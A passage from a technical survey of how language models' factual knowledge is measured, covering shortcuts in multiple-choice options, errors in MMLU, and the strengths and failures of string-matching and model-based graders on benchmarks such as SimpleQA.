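| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |

Plain guessing accounts for the whole drop in the two Llama 3 models shown and for most of the drop in the others. Of the ten models, Falcon has the largest drop that guessing doesn't explain, at 3.6 points.

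Small effects can still matter when models have similar scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) moved models by up to eight places in a ranking by changing details such as the order of the options or how the software extracts the answer. Adding more options does not necessarily solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, which has more options than MMLU, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best with the original order and lost substantial accuracy after minor changes. The paper attributes this to a reliance on position, but models trained on the questions in their published order might behave in the same way.

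### Hiding the question

A model given only the answer options should score at chance if the options carry no information about the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three benchmarks, including MMLU. In 11 of 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common letter. To test for memorization, they also showed the models the question with four identical copies of the right answer. A model could then find the correct letter only if it had memorized it, and none did much better than the baseline.

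Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). On questions held out from training, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options added in MMLU-Pro, and their style may have made them easier to recognize. The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but a model that can see the question may not use them.

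Some clues to the right answer have nothing to do with the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives the example of a question about how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

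Models that see only the options sometimes work out what the question must have been. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the written reasoning of models tested this way. When a model guessed the question on MMLU, its guess matched the real one in 77% of the cases with a right answer and 13% of those with a wrong answer. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these texts passed several consistency checks. A model that reconstructs a question and then answers it has used much of the knowledge the question was meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore reports a shortcut only when models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was.

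The wording of the options largely determines whether someone can answer without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The options are usually complete statements of law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the phrase in the civil code. Someone who knows the code could recognize the real rule from the options alone.

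Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders, and removed every question it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, slightly below chance, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right from the options alone. After Ovcharov corrected for the models' preferences for certain answer letters, four of 18 models beat chance by between 8 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 26.5 points (GPT-5.6). The other 14 stayed within about 3 points of chance. Filtering a test with one model may therefore leave clues that a stronger model can use.

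On another law exam, LEXam, the options just referred to statements in the question ("i and iii"), and models that saw only the options scored at chance. Models should also score at chance on Furset's birthplace without the question, because Førde, Askvoll, Stryn and Florø are all places in western Norway and nothing in the list indicates which one is correct. If the options were Askvoll, Rome, Lima and Osaka, a model that saw the question could answer it just by recognizing a Norwegian name.

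### Answering the same questions without options

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, both with and without the answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion weights scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason. Guessing explains only part of this gap. The researchers added the expected gain from guessing to each free-answer score (for four options, 0.75 × score + 0.25), which raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 77.3% to 83%. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options.

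A model might also calculate an answer that is slightly off and then choose the nearest option. This happened in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The free-answer scores may be somewhat too low, because the rule-based grading program could reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. To limit this problem, the researchers kept only questions whose reference answers the program could handle, many of them mathematical. They also found that multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-answer performance when models reasoned before seeing the options.

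Answers in ordinary language need a more flexible grader. Chandak and colleagues use a method they call answer matching, in which the tested model writes a free answer and a second model compares it with the reference answer. To check the method, they had people grade responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured how well each automatic method agreed with the human grades using Scott's π:

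π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Recent models used as matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On mathematics problems, where software can check free answers exactly, the researchers could calculate π without human graders.

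| Method on the mathematics problems | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion weights) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |

Multiple-choice results were compared with whether the model's free answer was right, so the two methods disagree whenever the model succeeds in one format and fails in the other. The low value for multiple choice reflects these disagreements and doesn't mean that the software misread the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free answer. Multiple choice is therefore a poor indicator of which problems a model can solve without seeing the options.

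On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and the best model tested reached 60%. Several of OpenAI's models rose in the rankings, while some open models fell, including a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. Many questions in the original benchmarks make little sense without their options or have several valid answers. Removing them eliminated more than half of the set and shifted the balance towards science and mathematics. The matcher's errors also affect the scores, and Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague or multiple answers.

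### Errors in MMLU

Even an exact grader gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts examine 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions, called MMLU-Redux, had an error. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

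The experts first checked whether the question and its options were clear. They then checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether MMLU marks that option as the answer. Some of the faults they found are specific to multiple choice. Two options can mean the same thing, or the correct answer may be missing because someone cut a list of five options to four. In the formal logic questions, MMLU marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they are equivalent.

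Errors in MMLU are unevenly distributed across subjects. In virology, 57% of the examined questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong reference answer. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the full virology sample and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% and tied for first once the researchers removed the faulty questions.

As expected, models generally did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, however, their scores on faulty questions were similar or higher. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized MMLU's answers during training.

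A model can score above 93.5% even though 6.49% of the questions contain errors, because it can still choose the expected option on an unclear question. But when the best models all score around 90%, a lead of one or two points is smaller than the share of faulty questions.

### Free answers can be guessed too

A model can still guess when a test gives no answer options. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) examined how much BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences, relied on the names in the LAMA questions. Asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT correctly answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, it wrongly answered Italian. The first answer would be marked correct, but the second suggests that BERT had inferred both from the names.

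The researchers first deleted all questions whose subject contained the answer, such as one about the maker of the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of the set, including 81% of the questions about manufacturers. To find less obvious clues in people's names, they asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". If the right answer was among BERT's top three answers for either the first name or the surname, they deleted the question. They applied this second filter to questions about languages, nationality, and places of birth and death.

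| Questions | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| Without answers contained in the subject's name | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2% | 23.0% |

The deleted questions might have been about better-known people. To address this, the study also tested a version of BERT that received a numerical representation of each entity, learned from Wikipedia, instead of the entity's name. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after the deletions, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a model that could not read the names. BERT is old, and its figures cannot be applied to recent models, but names still contain the same clues.

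Other relations have so few common answers that a model can do well without recognizing the entity at all. As with countries, *When Not to Trust Language Models* found high accuracy on PopQA's colour questions regardless of the subject's popularity. If 40% of the answers about colour were "red" (an invented figure), a model that always answered "red" would score 40%. In general, if a guess succeeds with probability g, the expected score is

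s = x + (1 − x)g

which gives

x = (s − g)/(1 − g)

The formula for MMLU is the special case where g, the chance of guessing correctly, is 1/4. With g = 0.4, a score of 70% would mean the model knows only half the answers, a larger correction than MMLU requires. For a birthplace such as Askvoll, g is well below 1%, so the correction is negligible.

In a multiple-choice test, the number of options gives at least a baseline value for g, the chance of guessing correctly. In a free-answer test, g varies by relation and depends on what a model can infer from a name. An evaluator could estimate it by always giving the most common answer for each relation, or by asking the model about invented people with realistic names. A single correction for a whole set such as PopQA would be too small for questions about countries and too large for questions about birthplaces.

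### What speaks for multiple choice

Multiple choice has strong practical advantages. A program can grade a million answers by comparing letters, and two evaluators who run it on the same outputs will get the same score. No one has to decide whether "Askvoll municipality" or "a village near Førde" counts as "Askvoll". Chandak and colleagues, who favour free answers, accept that multiple choice is harder to manipulate and suggest reporting it alongside answer matching. An unusually high score on answer matching but not on multiple choice would then raise suspicion.

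Multiple choice is less certain to be cheaper than it used to be. Grading a single letter costs very little, but models that reason in writing often solve the problem first and then go through the options one by one, which adds to the cost. When Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models, multiple choice cost at least as much as answer matching with most of the graders they tried.

Options also make a question more precise. "Norway", "western Norway" and "Askvoll" could all be true answers to "Where was Arve Furset born?", but a list of four municipalities shows how specific the answer has to be. SimpleQA had to achieve the same precision through the wording of each question. Some exam questions, such as those that ask for the best of four explanations, cannot be asked without options.

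### The same fact in both formats

An evaluator who suspects that a model has learned something about Furset's birthplace can use both formats. The evaluator can first ask the open question, then offer the four places as choices in four rotations, so that Askvoll appears once at each letter.

| Open question | Four rotations | What this supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askvoll | Askvoll each time | The model can state the birthplace | Whether it would also do so in a biography |
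| Askvoll | Another place | The model can produce the right name | Whether it can do so reliably, and why the options misled it |
| Bergen | Askvoll each time | The model prefers Askvoll to the other three places | Whether that preference has anything to do with Furset |
| Bergen | A different place in different rotations | The model cannot reliably state or recognize the birthplace | Whether its weights hold the fact anyway |

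A model that picked at random would choose Askvoll in all four rotations only once in 256 attempts. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the third row, but a general preference for the word "Askvoll" would produce the same pattern. The evaluator can test for this preference by keeping the four options and changing the person. If the model still chooses Askvoll for a musician born in Stryn, its earlier choice is no evidence that it connects Askvoll with Furset. If it switches to Stryn, it probably associates each musician with the right place, even though it answered "Bergen" when it had to produce Furset's birthplace itself.

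## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference

A model can phrase the reference answer in many ways. If the reference for Arve Furset's birthplace is "Askvoll", the response "He comes from Askvoll in Norway" should count as correct and "Bergen" should not. Two answers are equivalent if they state the same fact in reply to the same question, so equivalence depends on the question. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are equivalent if someone asks for the year Barack Obama was born, but not if they ask for the date.

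A response can also be correct without being equivalent to any reference, because a question may have several true answers and the test may list only some of them. A grader that is given only the references can check equivalence, but it will reject true answers missing from the list.

### Matching strings

The simplest method is exact match. The software ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, and accepts a response only if the remaining string is identical to a reference. "Askvoll." passes and "Askvoll, Norway" fails. A softer variant, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the response, then

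F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Askvoll", the answer "Askvoll, Norway" has a token precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2/3. But if the reference is "Askvoll, Norway", the wrong answer "Bergen, Norway" still scores 1/2.

For PopQA, *When Not to Trust Language Models* counts a response as correct if any part of it exactly matches one of the question's reference answers. This substring rule accepts a full sentence containing the reference answer "Askvoll", but it rejects a correct answer that uses an unlisted name. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about Beijing's former name. "Jicheng" is correct, but both exact match and the substring rule reject it when the reference is "Peking".

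The substring rule also accepts some wrong answers. If the reference is "Askvoll", it accepts "Førde, Askvoll, Stryn or Florø", although the model has only listed guesses, and it accepts "not in Askvoll but in Bergen". If the reference were "Rome", it would accept "Romeo, Michigan".

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured this trade-off on 141 answers from two recent models. People had judged 115 of the answers right and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the right answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. Accepting any response that contained a reference answer reduced the number of right answers rejected to 19 but accepted two wrong ones.

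### How far string matching understated accuracy

Deciding whether an answer matches the reference became a serious problem when models began to answer in sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten searched Wikipedia, and the other two were closed-book versions of InstructGPT, one of which received 64 example questions with answers. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system produced them, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

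| System | Accuracy by exact match | Accuracy by human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT with 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², which searches Wikipedia | 53.2% | 73.1% |

The examples raised InstructGPT's score by 21 points under exact match but by only 4 points under human judgment. They probably did more to shorten its answers than to make them correct. EMDR² ranked first under exact match, but InstructGPT with examples ranked first under human judgment.

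Exact match rejected 493 correct answers. Half of them had the same meaning as a reference answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions whose list of reference answers was incomplete, and 15% gave either more or less detail than the reference.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems and also found that the grading method changed their ranking. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 and Bing Chat swapped the top two places when people graded the answers, and one system rose from last to third. But on TriviaQA, both methods produced the same ranking.

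### Grading with a second model

A language model can recognise many equivalent answers that string matching misses, but early model graders were easy to mislead. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers that InstructGPT had given with invented support. When used as graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them and GPT-4 accepted nine. The researchers concluded at the time that nothing could replace human judgment.

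SimpleQA has used a model grader from the start. A version of ChatGPT receives the question, the reference and the response, and assigns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues define a response as correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, and as incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge such as "I think". A response that neither fully gives the reference nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

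One example question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect under these definitions, although it would be correct under the substring rule. A reply telling the user to search the internet counts as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each of the three grades and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. If the sample was random, the true rate of disagreement is probably below about 2.4%. They describe this as an informal check, though, and a grader with a low overall error rate can still often be wrong about one type of response.

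In another audit, a third annotator answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read those 56 and found that 15 were right. These 15 were 1.5% of all the answers but 27% of the rejections, so an evaluator who wants to study a model's mistakes would first have to check the rejected answers. The researchers did not look for wrong answers among the 944 that the grader accepted.

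### How SimpleQA Verified changed the rules

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) systematically searched for weaknesses in the grader. Their benchmark is a selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that leaves out many of the faulty ones. They collected responses from several models and had the original grader mark each one ten times, with its output randomness set high. Then they read the responses whose grades varied most.

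Some of these responses gave the right answer but added information. One response to a question about who governed Assam between two dates in 1949 named Sri Prakasa, as the reference did, and added when his term ended. Other responses gave a number close to the reference, or claimed that the information did not exist. This method finds cases where the grader's verdicts differ, but it can't find an error that the grader repeats all ten times.

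The largest change concerns numbers. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each reference where an approximate answer made sense. Counts of up to 50 still have to be exact. Quantities between 51 and 10,000 generally get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%.

One question is how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and other bodies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. The old grader marked this wrong, but it now counts as correct because it falls within the new accepted range of 8,199 to 8,365.

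Some margins are debatable. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference answer is 2,111,578, but any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 counts as correct. With the new ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions (before the final selection) rose from 56.5% to 58.4%, although the model had not changed.

Under the new instructions, the grader also judges only the direct answer and ignores additional information that does not contradict the reference. A response may hedge or mention several candidates if it eventually settles on one, which is then the answer graded. Otherwise it counts as not attempted, so a model can't be graded correct for listing every plausible place. Such a list may still help the model's score, depending on how much credit the test gives for abstentions.

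Applied to Furset, the three methods would give these results:

| Response | Exact match | Substring rule | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askvoll | Right | Right | Correct |
| Probably Askvoll, but I'm not sure. | Wrong | Right | Correct |
| Askvoll, where Edvard Grieg was also born. | Wrong | Right | Correct, although Grieg was born in Bergen |
| Førde, Askvoll, Stryn or Florø. I don't know which. | Wrong | Right | Not attempted |
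| Not Askvoll but Bergen. | Wrong | Right | Incorrect |
| Somewhere in western Norway. | Wrong | Wrong | Not attempted |

The false remark about Grieg doesn't affect the grade because the test covers only the birthplace. A response graded correct in SimpleQA Verified can therefore still contain false statements.

Wrong answers remain hard to distinguish from abstentions. For a reference of 120,000 with a small allowed margin, the new instructions class "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test in the style of SimpleQA, the original grading instructions often led the grader to mark wrong answers as not attempted. On one model's responses, the grader agreed with experts about this distinction in only 75.27% of cases under the original instructions, compared with 97.58% under revised ones.

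### Answers that are true but less precise

A grader that accepts only "Askvoll" gives no credit for "western Norway", although that answer contains some information. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed GRANOLA, which gives credit for such answers. They took 12,452 questions from EntityQuestions and had a language model write coarser versions of each reference, guided by descriptions from Wikidata. For example, the references for the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England, from most to least specific.

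A response is accurate in GRANOLA if it matches any of the levels. A separate score for informativeness rewards detail:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the position of the most detailed reference that the response matches, and λ sets how quickly the reward falls. With λ = 0.7, the reward is 1 for Westcliff-on-Sea, about 0.5 for Essex and about 0.25 for England. A response that matches nothing gets 0.

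When Google's PaLM 2 models answered in the usual way, accepting coarser answers raised their accuracy by only about 5 points. The models mostly gave detailed answers, many of them wrong. Yona and colleagues then drew several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common. For Mark Bils's birthday, for example, ChatGPT had given 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. These answers share the year 1958, which is correct. With this procedure, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

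It also changed the effect of popularity. Accuracy on the detailed references fell steeply for little-known entities, but accuracy leveled off when a match at any level of detail counted as correct. This suggests that the models held rough information about many obscure entities. However, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, coarse answers are easier to guess, for instance from a person's name, so guessing may explain part of the flat curve. A correction for guessing would have to assume a higher chance of success at each coarser level.

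Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replace the arbitrary λ with a measure of how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and treat a single day as full precision:

value of a correct date = log(1,000 / years left open) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

A correct day is worth 1, a month about 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong date loses a full point at any level of detail.

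They also trained four models to answer only at the level of precision on which their own repeated answers agreed. When coarser true answers counted as correct, accuracy on questions about dates rose by 9 to 42 points. The training was meant to adjust precision and supplied no correct dates the models had lacked, so a gain under such a rule is not evidence of new knowledge. Ellinger and Groh also count an answer as wrong if it is more detailed than the reference, because the reference cannot confirm the extra detail. A correct full date is therefore marked wrong if Wikidata lists only the year.

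Outside dates and places, it is harder to say which of two answers is more precise. Two people who compared 200 pairs of answers from these models agreed in only 68% of cases. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic measure that needs no reference and gives coarser answers higher scores. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, the same sentence with "California" scores 40, and with "the United States" it scores 55. The measure correctly orders 89% of pairs taken from a single question's list of references. But Ellinger and Groh found that it agreed with human judgements of the answer pairs less well than a simple word count did. It also does not measure whether an answer is true, so it can only supplement a grader.

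### Looking beyond the reference list

Feng and colleagues designed their grader, FactForm, to handle correct answers that are missing from the reference list. It searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. A model summarizes the results in a short note. The grading model then fills in a fixed form, recording whether the response commits to an answer, how that answer relates to the references, what the note and the model's own knowledge imply, and whether the response contains a false statement about what was asked.

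A program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1. A match with a reference scores 1, and a response that offers several candidates scores 0.25. If nothing matches, the program uses the note to set the score where possible. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even when the answer matches a reference. The grading model's overall estimate of whether the answer is right makes up a tenth of the final score.

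The researchers tested FactForm on new answers from five older systems. They had people check 400 of these against the facts instead of the references, and compared the graders on the 384 that were clearly right or wrong. In the table, the error on wrong answers is their average score (ideally 0), and the error on right answers is the average amount by which their scores fell below 1.

| Grader | Error on wrong answers | Error on right answers | Average of the two |
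|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Response contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Model that sees the references and answers yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm's advantage comes from correct answers that the references omit. In the source dataset, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct. The yes-or-no grader made fewer errors than FactForm on answers labelled correct. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, and with a different grading model its average error was no longer lower than that of the simpler model graders. For a birthplace with one settled name, a plain comparison with the reference is probably better.

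### How well model graders agree with people

Recent graders agree closely with people on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Cohen's κ, which like Scott's π corrects for chance agreement, was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the grader agreed with one annotator 98.0% of the time on questions with a single answer and 99.3% of the time on questions with several. The grader that Ellinger and Groh used agreed with one annotator on 92.71% of 96 answers, in a task that allowed several levels of detail.

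A model grader can agree with raters less often when responses are longer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o with grading instructions designed for wordy responses. On 235 of these responses, GPT-4o agreed with two raters 90.2% and 86.0% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time.

These percentages also depend on which responses people check. Gekhman and colleagues used a model grader only for answers that had failed exact match. It accepted 2,887 of them and rejected 311,324. The researchers checked a random sample of 135 from each group. They estimated that about 130 of the 2,887 acceptances were wrong, and found no wrongful rejections. But finding no errors in a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. The grader could therefore have rejected more than 6,000 correct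 answers, over twice the total number it accepted.

Model graders may also rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference. To test this, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the references with different answers and checked whether 13 graders followed the new ones. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B's grading accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% on science questions, but only from 99.2% to 85.7% on PopQA, perhaps because it had less knowledge about PopQA's obscure entities that could conflict with the reference. In the other version, its accuracy on PopQA hardly changed. A grader that overrides references may accept a right answer when the reference is wrong, but the score then depends partly on the grader's own knowledge.

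### When a change of grader reorders models

Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. If the grader rejects a share m of its right answers and accepts a share f of its wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If m and f are the same for every model and m + f is below 1, the grader changes the models' scores but not their order. The order can change only if m or f differs between models. If exact match accepted no wrong answers in the 2023 comparison, it rejected 82% of the right answers from InstructGPT without examples, 55% of those from InstructGPT with examples and 27% of those from EMDR². These rejection rates differed far more than the models' true accuracy did.

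Model graders have made such gaps smaller. Chandak and colleagues switched between three grading models and found that rankings stayed highly stable and that none of the three seemed to favour its own answers. Grading errors can still reverse a close ranking. If model A is right on 52% of questions and model B on 50%, but the grader rejects 8% of A's right answers and 2% of B's, the measured scores are 47.8% and 49%. This could happen if A rounds its numbers and the grader accepts only exact ones.

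Haas and colleagues report scores of 52.3 for GPT-5 and 51.9 for OpenAI's o3, both marked by the same grader. That 0.4-point difference is much smaller than the 1.9 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from the numeric ranges alone. A score from the original SimpleQA grader therefore can't be compared this precisely with one from the revised grader, even on identical questions.

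## Errors in the reference answers and bias in the choice of questions

If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect grader can mark a true answer wrong or a false one right. A score can also mislead when every reference is correct, because the questions may be a poor sample of the facts it is meant to represent. Checking sources can correct a wrong reference, but it can't fix a poor choice of questions, such as 119 questions about the same kind of town.

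### How a reference answer goes wrong

Some errors arise because a question has more than one correct answer. "What is Michael Jordan's occupation?" could refer to the basketball player or to a well-known machine learning researcher. If a program builds the question from the researcher's triple, "basketball player" is marked wrong. The wording can also be ambiguous, as when a SimpleQA question asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Adding detail to the question usually helps. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for which GPT-5 writes and revises the questions. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the revision specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

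A clear question can still have several true answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so if the reference answer gives only one year, the other is wrongly marked incorrect. Sources may also disagree. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A model that learned the date from one site is marked wrong if the annotators relied on the other.

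PopQA takes its reference answers from Wikidata, so its grader can reject a correct answer that Wikidata omits. If the entry for Arve Furset listed only "composer", for example, the grader would reject "keyboard player". *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) estimates the scale of such omissions in a related task, in which models extract facts from documents. Two other models judged samples of the extracted facts that the benchmark's labels counted as wrong. By their judgments, an estimated 20.5% of those from a Qwen model and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1 were supported by the documents but missing from the labels. These percentages can't be applied to PopQA because they come from models' judgments of facts extracted from documents.

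Finally, facts change. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* depends on the season, so SimpleQA's writers had to specify one. Giordano and Razniewski sorted 100 random entities from their test by how stable the knowledge about them is. They expected no change for 46%, such as historical events and dead people, and thought change unlikely for another 29%. The remaining 25% included young public figures, about whom a reference can become false within a few years.

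### The audit of SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues also measured how many of these faults remained in SimpleQA, in the same audit that exposed some of the grader's mistakes. The third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and 41 of the answers really did differ from the reference. Seven were incomplete, for example giving a year when the question asked for a month and year. In six, the annotator contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or references, which gives the estimate of about 3%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is between roughly 2% and 4%.

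The audit detects a problem only when the third annotator gives a different answer. If all three annotators use a Wikipedia page with a wrong date, they will agree and the error will go undetected. An ambiguous question will also go undetected if all three read it the same way. Wikipedia is a source for about four fifths of the questions, so the annotators probably often shared sources, and the 3% estimate may be too low.

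An error rate of this size does little to most scores. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound questions, e the share of faulty ones, and g how often the model's response matches a faulty reference. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + eg

If 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers (e = 3%) and a model never matches those answers (g = 0), it scores 48.5% when it answers half of the sound questions correctly and about 92% when it answers 95% of them correctly. Faulty questions can separate the scores of two models with the same accuracy on sound questions (a) by at most three points. The gap is that large only if one model matches every faulty reference answer and the other matches none.

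### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues considered both the reference answers and the choice of questions when they cut SimpleQA down to SimpleQA Verified. They recorded the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The score combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right, and it is close to plain accuracy for this model, which attempts nearly every question.

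| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' crawling choices | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
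| Accept ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all leading models answered | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first step alone removed 1,231 questions, because annotators had often written several from one page. Other questions came from different pages but followed nearly the same pattern. SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the set. Smaller clusters cover episodes of *South Park* and the codes of Indian transport offices. Haas and colleagues suspect that incentives led annotators to reuse a type of question that had worked.

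Removing these clusters hardly changed Gemini's score, but it could matter more for another model. One that had learned a single list of Colombian founding dates could gain up to 2.7 points. Repetition also makes a test less informative than its length suggests. If a model's results on any two of m similar questions have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about its average accuracy as this number of independent questions:

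m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 119 questions and an invented correlation of 0.3, the result is 119 / 36.4, or about three questions.

Haas and colleagues next removed every question with a source on a site that uses robots.txt to keep its pages out of the training of Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Website owners use this file to tell automated programs what they may collect. This step removed almost a third of the remaining questions. It makes the test fairer to developers who respect the owners' wishes, since an obscure fact may appear on very few sites. But the test then covers only facts from sites without these restrictions, so a score on it may not hold for the rest of the web.

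Haas and colleagues then balanced the answer types and topics. Dates had made up almost a third of the answers, so a weakness with dates would have lowered a model's score a lot. The balanced mix is still a choice, and it may not match what people ask. The smaller set also gives less precise scores. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points with 4,326 independent questions and 1.6 with 1,000.

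To find faulty references, the researchers compared the listed sources with the answers of several models that could search the web. They corrected some references and removed 101 questions with ambiguous wording or more than one supported answer. They also removed 44 numerical questions for which no source came within 5% of the reference. Finally, they discarded questions that all the leading models could answer, because the cleaning had made the test easier. This lowered Gemini's score by almost three points.

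### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong can't tell whether the model or the reference is at fault. Suppose that a share π of the draft questions is faulty, and that the filter passes a share s of the sound questions and a share t of the faulty ones. The faulty share of the finished test is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)s)

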